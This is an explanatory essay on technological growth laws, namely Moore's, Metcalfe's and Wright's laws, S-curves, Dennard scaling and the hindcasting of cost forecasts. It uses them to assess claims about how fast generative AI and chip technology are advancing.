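# Moore's law, Metcalfe's law and the pace of generative AI

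## What does it mean to say that a technology grows linearly, exponentially or in jumps?

Moore's law and Metcalfe's law are rules of thumb about the growth of computing. Moore's law usually holds that the number of transistors on a microchip doubles about every two years. It goes back to an observation published in 1965 by Gordon Moore, who later cofounded the chipmaker Intel. Metcalfe's law, named after the Ethernet inventor Robert Metcalfe, holds that a network's value rises with the square of its number of users, so doubling the users quadruples the value.

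Commentators now apply both laws to generative AI. In *How Generative AI's Growth Embodies the Laws of Technology* (Government Technology, 2023), the columnist Paul Taylor called the technology "a victory lap for Moore's law" because chips had kept pace with the rapid growth in the size of AI models. He gave Metcalfe's law a smaller role, reasoning that more users produce more interactions from which an AI system can improve. Meeker, Simons and colleagues went further in *Trends* (2025), a slide report of more than 300 pages from the investment firm BOND. They used charts of computing power, prices, users and revenue to argue that the pace and scope of AI-related change were "indeed unprecedented, as supported by the data". Whether such claims are right depends on which quantity is growing and by what rule.

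Generative AI creates text, images, audio or code from patterns it has learned. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers train a model by adjusting the numbers inside it to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Researchers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Indian Express likens benchmarks to standardized exams.

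### The shapes of growth

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it gains the same percentage. Logistic and hyperbolic growth are variations on exponential growth. In the table, N is the quantity, t is time, and dN/dt is the speed at which N grows; the other letters are constants.

| Shape | Rule | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dN/dt = a | N = N₀ + at | N/a, so it lengthens as N grows |
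| Exponential | dN/dt = rN | N = N₀e^(rt) | (ln 2)/r, always the same |
| Logistic (S-curve) | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/L) | N = L/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) | About (ln 2)/r at first, then longer; no doubling is possible above L/2 |
| Hyperbolic | dN/dt = N²/C | N = C/(t* − t) | Half the time left until t* |

The doubling time is the easiest way to compare exponentials. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2/ln(1 + g) years. Moore's two-year doubling therefore amounts to growth of about 41% a year. For the training compute of notable language models, Meeker and colleagues give growth of 360% a year, which means multiplication by 4.6 annually and a doubling time of about five and a half months. (The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works only at low rates. Here it would give a little over two months.)

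Logistic growth is exponential growth with a ceiling. Yakovenko (2025) recounts in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the nineteenth-century mathematician Pierre Verhulst argued that a growing population must eventually exhaust its resources. Verhulst's equation multiplies the exponential growth rate by 1 − N/L, where N is the current quantity and L is the ceiling. Far below the ceiling, this factor is close to 1, so growth is nearly exponential. The yearly gain is largest at half the ceiling, the inflection point, and shrinks after that.

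If the sign of the brake is reversed, a larger population grows at a faster percentage rate. The doubling time then keeps shrinking, which is the definition of superexponential growth. In the hyperbolic case it shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years. Their reasoning was that humans can communicate and form coalitions, so that greater numbers might improve living conditions where in other species they only sharpen competition. The fit put infinity at late 2026, give or take five and a half years, and the authors' title named 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. (They print a doubling time of 0.445 times the years remaining, but their own formula and constants give 0.50.)

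According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), population growth began to fall behind the curve around 1993, more than three decades before the predicted date. Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola to newer data, got a singularity in 2030, and found that the curve described the period from 1700 to 2000 well but failed after that. The refitted curve gives a population of about 37 billion in 2023, when the actual population was about 8 billion. Because a population cannot become infinite, even a good hyperbolic fit implies that the pattern will break before the predicted date, but it doesn't show how.

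None of these four curves contains a jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. A moderate discontinuity equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Estimating that rate requires judgment, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes treating past progress as either linear or exponential, depending on the data.

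Whether a leap counts as a discontinuity can depend on which trend it is compared with. Suppose that a technology scores 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years and then leaps to 64 in the fifth. The leap would look like a modest surprise against a trend of annual doubling, which would have reached 64 two years later, but like a discontinuity against a straight line from the first score to the fourth, which would have taken another 23 years.

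### Telling an exponential from an S-curve

The table below shows three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at the same rate at first. The first doubles every year without limit. The other two follow S-curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
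| 7 | 128 | 114 | 126 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

After five years and a thirtyfold increase, the exponential and the lower S-curve differ by 3%, less than the error in most measurements of technology. Ten years later they differ by a factor of more than 30. As *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) points out, even a straight line can look like an exponential over short periods. Growth of 5% a year, for instance, stays within 1% of a straight line for the first three years.

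More precise data would help with the curves in the table, but not with every S-curve. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) constructed a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before that point could not reveal where the ceiling lies. They explain that, in general, early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate and very little about whatever will eventually slow it.

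Forecasters have run into this problem repeatedly. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and more predictions of an imminent peak followed. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that forecast a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide; by September 2021, when they wrote, the count was at least ten times as high. Such forecasts tend to underestimate growth. Fitted S-curves usually place the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, the fitting procedure also flattens the curve as early and as low as its constraints allow.

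The same ambiguity has come up with AI. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. It has reported that this horizon grows exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found an inflection point in June 2025. They wrote that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. Their second model, which treats reasoning as a separate technology with its own S-curve, gave forecasts close to METR's until about July 2026.

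Their inflection point fell five months before the newest model in their data, which is about where the bias that Sandberg and colleagues describe would put it. METR's chart has shown no such slowdown since. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the record up to its last entry in May 2026 and did not dispute its exponential growth. This counts against an inflection in mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling at a higher level.

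Knowledge of the mechanism can distinguish the shapes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, consider three paths to 2030 plausible: progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They give possible causes for the first and third. Shortages of data or energy would act as the brake in Verhulst's equation, while AI systems that speed up AI research would act as the reversed brake that produces superexponential growth.

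### Why one record can be both exponential and linear

On an ordinary chart, the vertical axis rises in equal amounts, such as 10, 20, 30. On a logarithmic chart, it rises in equal multiples, such as 10, 100, 1,000. If a quantity doubles every year, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, its base-2 logarithm, the number of doublings so far, goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The quantity grows exponentially and its logarithm grows linearly, so both descriptions are correct. The Indian Express presents METR's chart as an example of an exponential curve, and in the same article METR's cofounder Beth Barnes expresses surprise at "such a straight line".

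For transistors this is harmless, because they can be counted and anyone can convert one chart into the other. Capability has no natural unit, so the choice of scale matters more. Many benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, which cannot exceed 100 and so cannot grow exponentially for long, even if the underlying ability does. METR chose task length partly because it has no upper limit. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon, unlike a transistor count, is a statistical estimate, and that equal steps on its logarithmic axis are not equally hard. In METR's 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than those that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure that combines many benchmarks, avoids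 tying its scores to human time, but its units are harder to interpret.

The choice of scale also affects which curve seems to fit best. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so every doubling carries equal weight. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the time horizon itself, so the few largest and most recent values dominate. The S-curve has a far smaller error than METR's exponential when both are measured in units of time, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because the two fits were solving different problems.

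### Five meanings of "pace"

"Pace" can refer to at least five quantities. Inputs are what goes into an AI system, such as chips, data and training compute. Price is the cost of a given amount of computing or AI output. Capability is what the systems can do. Adoption is how many people and firms use them. Economic value is what that use is worth to users or the companies that sell the systems.

Meeker and colleagues chart all five together as unprecedented change. For adoption, they report 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in April 2025. They estimate that the leading American developer of language models had 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion, a rough indicator of value, and computing expenses of $5 billion, the cost of an input. News coverage often covers only one quantity without saying so. For example, *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026) compares AI with Moore's law on price alone.

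Moore's law concerns inputs and price, specifically how many components fit on a chip and how cheaply. Metcalfe's law relates a network's value to its number of users, without specifying how that number changes over time. If the number of users doubled every year, the network's value would quadruple every year, and if the number of users stopped growing, so would the value. Taylor's extension to AI concerns capability, since a model that improves through feedback from its users becomes more capable.

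A forecast about one of these quantities may not hold for another. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *We're on AI time now and you better get used to it*, proposed that Moore's law had given way to an "AI Model Law" under which capabilities double every three months. Moore's law describes transistor counts, but Ulanoff gave no unit for capability, so the two rates cannot be compared. Even with a unit, capability might grow linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute added ten points to a benchmark score. If compute multiplied by 4.6 every year, the score would rise by about 6.6 points a year.

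Adoption can diverge from capability in the same way. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that more than half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably still below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

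## What did Moore's law claim, and how well did it hold?

Moore's law began as an argument about cost. In 1965 Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine transistors and other electronic components on one piece of silicon. Moore recalled in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that most of these circuits had gone into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles, and it wasn't clear that they would ever make electronics cheap. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he argued that they would. The growth rate that later became famous takes up one paragraph of the article.

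### The cheapest number of components

Adding components to a simple circuit costs almost nothing, because the manufacturer uses an equivalent piece of silicon in an equivalent package. Each added component therefore lowers the cost per component. But it also adds a place where a defect can ruin the circuit, so the yield (the share of circuits that work) falls. Beyond a certain number of components, the loss from defects outweighs the saving. A chart of cost per component against number of components is therefore U-shaped.

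A simple model, which isn't Moore's own, shows how the curve works. Suppose that a circuit costs C to make, contains n components and works with probability e^(−n/m), where m is larger if the factory produces fewer defects. The cost per working component is then

(C/n) × e^(n/m)

and is lowest when n = m. If m is 50, each component costs 0.122C in a circuit of 10 components, 0.054C in a circuit of 50 and 0.273C in a circuit of 200. If the manufacturer halves the defect rate, m rises to 100. The cheapest circuit then has twice as many components, each at half the previous cost.

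According to Moore, the cost per component in 1965 was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. The number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. His forecast was for the most economical chip, and a manufacturer willing to throw away more defective circuits could always build a larger one.

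Moore had little evidence for the trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew it through five data points from 1959 to 1964. *Establishing Moore's Law*, a history by Mollick (2006), reports that the last point represented a product Fairchild was still developing.

Even the arithmetic was loose. Tom Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report (2004) that 50 components doubling every year would become 1,600 in 1970 and 51,200 in 1975, which doesn't match the article's forecasts. The article's 1975 figure makes sense if the count starts from a single transistor in 1959 and doubles every year, reaching 64 components in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. But the same trend gives 2,048 for 1970, so the article's 1970 forecast fits even worse than Halfhill thought. Moore told Scientific American that precision hadn't mattered to the argument.

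### The revision of 1975

The ten-year forecast was quite accurate. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) explained the 65,000-fold growth since 1959. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had increased density about 32 times, which together account for a factor of 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that used more of the chip's surface for components and less for the wiring and insulation between them.

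Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but thought that clever design had little more to add. The charge-coupled device, a new type of memory, already packed its elements almost as tightly as possible, which left room for at most another factor of four. Without further gains from design, he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches growth of 640-fold in 16 years, which is a doubling every 21 months.

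Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* says instead that Moore changed the rate to reflect the industry's move from dense memory chips to processors. Moore's paper doesn't give that reason, and its data point for 1975 is a memory chip.

Moore's new rate was about right, but partly by luck. Mollick recounts that charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. The gains from cleverness stopped almost immediately, so the number of components fell below Moore's forecast. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last when the industry changed.

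Moore also left data for 1965 to 1968 out of his 1975 chart, because no product of those years came close to what manufacturers could have built. This was reasonable for a chart of the production frontier. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the chart in Science and Scientific American as one of circuit complexity in general, and it seemed to show almost 20 years of uninterrupted growth.

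Later data are a better test. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling time of about 26 months. The trend accounted for 76% of the variation. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* describes chips with 30 billion transistors in 2017 as still complying with the 1975 prediction. But 65,000 components in 1975, doubling every two years, would have become 136 billion by 2017. The actual count implies a doubling time of about 27 months. That three-month error is small for a 42-year forecast, though it makes the predicted count 4.5 times the actual one.

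### Eighteen months and "computing power"

The most popular version of the law has a doubling time of 18 months, a figure Moore denied ever proposing. In a conference speech reported by eWeek, he attributed it to David House, an Intel executive. According to eWeek, House applied it to the number of transistors, but according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*, he was talking about performance, which could double sooner than the transistor count because smaller transistors were also faster. Halfhill, in Microprocessor Report, thought people had split the difference between 12 and 24 months. Moore's attribution to House seems the best evidence of where the figure came from, and the performance version explains how it could be consistent with transistor counts doubling every two years.

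Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over decades. Starting from 50 components in 1965, Halfhill calculated how many each version would predict for 2004:

| Doubling time | Predicted transistors in 2004 |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 27.4 trillion |
| 18 months | 3.3 billion |
| 24 months | 37 million |

The Intel processors in Halfhill's comparison had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. Halfhill considered the 24-month version the most accurate, but applied it from 1965, ten years before Moore proposed it. If the 50 components from 1965 double every year until 1975 and every two years after that, the prediction for 2004 is about 1.2 billion, more than any of those chips had.

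People also disagree about what is supposed to double. The number of transistors on a chip equals density times area, so it can grow faster than density if chips get bigger. In the speech reported by eWeek, Moore expected density to double only every three years. Speed can rise without extra transistors. In Mollick's example, Intel's 486 processor went from 20 million instructions per second in 1989 to 41 million in 1991 with the same transistor count. Processors are less dense than memory chips and would have fallen below the memory trend, so people often charted their speed instead and called that Moore's law too.

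At the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's law, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, illustrated what the law had achieved by saying that Intel's chips had improved 3,500-fold in performance and 90,000-fold in energy efficiency (Fortune, 2015). Doubling every two years from Intel's first processor in 1971 would have given a factor of about four million. Over the same period, Krzanich's figures correspond to doubling every 3.7 years for performance and every 2.7 years for efficiency.

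### Dennard scaling

For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. Dennard, Gaensslen and other engineers at IBM had worked out why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974). They considered the standard type of transistor, in which the voltage on a gate switches a current on or off. A thin layer of insulator separates the gate from the silicon.

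Their recipe was to divide every dimension by the same factor, κ, including the thickness of the insulator, and to divide the voltages by κ as well. They also increased the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct by κ. Because voltage and distance shrink together, the electric field stays the same, and the transistor works as before. The other changes follow:

| Quantity | Change | If κ = 1.4 |
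|---|---|---|
| Voltage and current | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Capacitance (charge stored per volt) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay (capacitance × voltage / current) | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor (voltage × current) | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 1.96 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), the scaling factor κ was typically 1.4. Each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, without using more power or costing more. Dennard and colleagues tested the scaling rules by comparing conventional transistors with ones a fifth of the size, and the electrical behaviour scaled almost exactly as predicted.

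They also found an exception. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and this leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. Engineers could tolerate the leakage while voltages were high, but by the mid-2000s it prevented them from lowering the voltage further.

In the National Research Council's formula, power per unit of area is proportional to the number of transistors in that area, times their capacitance, times the clock rate (how many cycles a chip runs per second), times the square of the voltage. Under Dennard scaling, each generation multiplies this by κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1. If the voltage stays fixed, the last term becomes 1 and power per unit of area rises by a factor of κ², nearly doubling every generation. If the clock rate stays fixed too, power per unit of area still rises by 40%.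 Practice had never matched the theory perfectly. Voltages stayed at 5 volts during the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power densities rose even when voltages fell.

Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip instead of making a single one faster. In December 2004, Halfhill noted in Microprocessor Report that Intel had retreated from higher clock rates for the Pentium 4, and warned readers not to mistake this for the end of Moore's law, which concerns the number of components. That number kept rising, but programs now had to divide their work among cores to benefit fully. Engineers kept shrinking transistors by changing their materials and shape. Intel's Mark Bohr, quoted by Rambus, listed strained silicon, metal gates and multiple gates among the new techniques.

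Heat still constrains processors. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes the newest generations as near a thermal limit.

### A target that firms agreed to meet

Moore told Scientific American in 1997 that the law had partly become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive and put in the effort to do so. The curve also helped Intel's Japanese rivals. Once they saw that memory chips went from 1 megabit to 4, 16 and 64, Moore said, they knew where the industry was going and became formidable competitors.

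No chipmaker could keep up with Moore's law alone, because each generation of chips needed new materials and machines from other companies, which had to start work years in advance. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore and close associates promoted the law heavily for this reason. They also established industry roadmaps, first national and then international, which set the direction and pace of innovation.

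Lécuyer believes Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Moore described its origins more casually, telling Mollick that probably nobody had planned a business around the 1975 forecast. The law became steadier as the industry organised itself around it. Early versions lasted only a few years before someone changed them, while the version that took hold in the late 1970s lasted almost two decades. Mollick attributes this partly to foreign competition and to standard products and manufacturing methods. The curve is therefore smooth partly because firms were meeting a shared deadline, and it would be risky to expect the same regularity from a technology without one.

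The international roadmap ended in 2016. According to Vice, participation had fallen, and large chip buyers such as Apple and Qualcomm increasingly dictated what they needed. The engineering association IEEE sponsors a successor, the *IRDS*, which covers whole computing systems as well as chips.

### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

Manufacturers introduce new production processes in generations called nodes. Names such as "2 nm" no longer give the size of any part of the transistor. According to *Silicon-based Josephson junction field-effect transistors enabling cryogenic logic and quantum technologies* (2025), density doubled every two years until about 2017, although the 14 nm and 10 nm nodes took longer to develop.

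The gains are now much smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of many of the most advanced chips, began volume production at its 2 nm node, N2, in the fourth quarter of 2025, as planned. Tom's Hardware reports that N2 is 15% denser than the earlier N3E process for typical mixed designs and up to 20% denser for pure logic, the circuits that do the calculating. For A14, due in 2028, TSMC promises about 20% more density than N2. At 20% per node and roughly two and a half years between nodes, density would take more than nine years to double.

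New nodes still arrive regularly. TSMC plans to start volume production of A16 in 2027 and of A13 and A12 in 2029. A16 is a year later than first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029*. But TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July 2026 that developing a node and bringing it to high volume now takes five to seven years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026).

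Memory has fared worse than logic. *Exstill* (2026) estimates that SRAM, the fast memory on a processor, was only about a fifth as dense at 7 nm as ideal scaling from 65 nm would have made it, and that the step to 5 nm added just 13%. *The Future of Memory* (2025) states that conventional shrinking has ended for both SRAM and DRAM, the main memory of computers. The industry once used DRAM chips to measure Moore's law, but their cost per byte has been flat for more than a decade.

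Cost per transistor stopped falling before density gains shrank this much. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports an analysis by Google's Milind Shah, who found that the cost has been flat since the 28 nm node, which entered mass production in 2012. It now appears to be rising. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and the consulting firm Simon-Kucher puts the price of a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, compared with $20,000 at 3 nm. Paying 50% more for 15% to 20% more transistors raises the price per transistor by 25% to 30%, before any difference in yield.

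In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about manufacturing costs. In his model, the cost of a billion transistors on a large AI chip rises from about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node to about $11 at A16. Bajarin had to piece together much of the data and is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures.

### Has Moore's law ended?

People who say Moore's law has ended usually mean that shrinking has slowed or that transistors no longer get cheaper. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of chips made from extremely thin materials, treats it as settled that transistor scaling no longer follows the law, though it still uses a two-year doubling to judge the new chips' progress. TechInsights' *Moore’s Law broken?* applies a test Moore suggested in the 1990s, under which the law would fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than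 30%. The 50% increase in wafer prices is well above that, but prices include TSMC's profit as well as its costs.

People who say that Moore's law continues usually count transistors, regardless of how manufacturers fit them in. The final international roadmap predicted that conventional shrinking would stop being economical in 2021 but also, as HPCwire reported, that Moore's law would continue for some time. Both predictions could hold because the roadmap included stacking transistors in layers, which raises density without making them smaller. Manufacturers can also combine several chips in one package. But if they double the number of transistors by using twice as much silicon, the cost roughly doubles too. That wouldn't meet the definition in Intel's *Press Kit*, which requires the doubling to come "with minimal rise in cost".

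Predictions of the law's end have a poor record. Some companies expected the standard method of printing circuits with light to become useless by the mid-1980s, but the industry was still using it when Mollick wrote in 2006. In 1997, when Intel was building factories that cost more than $2.5 billion, Moore recalled that people had once worried about billion-dollar ones. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025) now puts the cost of a leading factory at $15 billion to $20 billion. The case that the economic version has ended is stronger than those earlier predictions because it rests on more than a decade of flat costs, not on a barrier that engineers might get around.

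Manufacturers have kept developing new nodes even though the cost per transistor has stopped falling. Bajarin credits AI companies, which earn enough from advanced chips to pay more for each transistor, and argues that without their demand, progress at the leading edge would probably have been much more limited.

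## Why do some technologies improve at a steady rate, and does the past rate predict the future one?

Chipmakers kept Moore's law going partly by organising themselves around it. But beer, polyester fibre and solar panels have also become cheaper at fairly steady percentage rates. One explanation is that technologies improve with time, as Moore's law suggests. The rival explanation is that they improve with production, because people learn to make things more cheaply by making a lot of them.

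### Learning by making

The older explanation is based on production. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright credited workers' experience and better tools, and did not consider improvements from new designs. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) gives a fall of only about 5% per doubling for materials. Under Wright's law, which extends this pattern to other products, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

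If c is the unit cost, t is time, x is cumulative production and the other letters are constants, the two laws are

Moore: c = Ae^(−mt)

Wright: c = Bx^(−w)

This version of Moore's law covers the cost of any technology, not just chips. Under Wright's law, each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so a 20% fall corresponds to w = 0.32. A government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it if Wright's law is right, but not if Moore's is.

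*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) offers a reason for the shape of Wright's curve. Suppose learners improve by mastering situations as they come up. If the situations are all about equally common, the share still unmastered falls exponentially. If many are rare, learners master the common ones early and wait longer and longer for the rest, which produces a curve like Wright's. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) applies Wright's law only to products already on the market, because costs may rise before that.

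### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two laws become identical if production grows exponentially. Let cumulative production be x = x₀e^(gt) and substitute it into Wright's law:

c = B(x₀e^(gt))^(−w) = Bx₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt)

The first part is a constant, so this is Moore's law with m = wg. If cost falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as in Wright's aircraft, and production doubles every two years, then cost falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year. A chart of cost against time would show a steady exponential decline, but nobody could tell from it whether time or production was responsible.

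Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies and found that cumulative production had risen roughly exponentially in almost every case. The rates of cost decline also closely matched Sahal's formula. Irregular growth in production should make the laws easier to tell apart, but Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that it seldom did for the 51 products and technologies they studied.

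A close link between production and cost wouldn't prove that production lowers costs, since lower prices also lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues cite work by Funk and Magee, who found significant improvements in technologies that manufacturers had barely begun to produce. The Second World War is a better test, because military demand drove production regardless of price. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) report that a study of the war supports Wright's claim that extra demand lowers prices, but that a simple exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. They regard the choice between the two laws as open.

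The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter more when production growth slows. At current growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a solar electricity cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 under plausible scenarios for the energy transition. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

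### Testing forecasts on the past

Nagy and colleagues tested the laws by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data available by some past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Their records ran for 10 to 39 years. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tested a formula based on annual production, as well as several combined formulas. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. But the Wright forecasts used actual production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

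Differences between technologies affected forecast errors about ten times as much as the choice of law. A formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Uncertainty also grew quickly as they forecast further ahead. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

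Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out why forecasts deteriorate. They described the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. An unusually expensive year has a permanent effect on later costs in a random walk but none in a conventional trend line, so the random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost.

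To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from the last m yearly changes and projected it forward. Their forecasts can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which contributes K²τ to the variance of the error. The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, and this mistake repeats every year, which contributes K²τ²/m. Together they give

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The table applies the formula to solar panels, for which K is about 0.15. An error factor of 2 means the actual cost is twice or half the forecast.

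| Years ahead | Typical error factor, 5 yearly changes | Typical error factor, 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies with more than 6,000 forecasts, each using only six years of data and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The discrepancy disappeared when they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next year. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, they found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

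With the carry-over included, they gave a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, when the price was 82 cents per watt. Their forecast of a 10% annual decline implies a price of about 30 cents in 2023, in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual 2023 price at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, so the price fell slightly faster than forecast.

The steady fall in the cost of wind turbines is a poor guide to the future cost of wind power. Turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so further savings on turbines reduce it less. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. They forecast no such floor for solar power because its installation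 costs have fallen along with the cost of panels.

### Which technologies have long records

Both hindcasting studies used whatever data existed. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures. Technologies that failed early are unlikely to have left such records.

Farmer and Lafond narrowed the sample further by dropping 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil and corn, because their costs showed no statistically significant decline. This was reasonable for studying how technologies improve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones will. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958. Solar panels have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while the cost of nuclear electricity has roughly doubled or tripled.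 Experts forecast badly here too, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades.

Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 were in the chemicals category, which included metals. Much of that data came from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Farmer and Lafond repeated their test on random halves of the sample and got similar results. This shows that the findings did not depend on a handful of technologies, but the halves came from the same selected pool.

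The studies are therefore good evidence that a technology with a record of getting cheaper will probably keep getting cheaper at a broadly similar rate. They are much weaker evidence about technologies with no record, or about measures of progress other than cost.

### The effort behind a steady rate

A constant rate of improvement can hide a rising bill. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, separated growth into two parts:

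growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

Chip density grew at a roughly constant rate, but the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as 6.8% a year, which means the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep chip density doubling every two years. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries. According to the blog Nintil, a later study also found it outside the United States.

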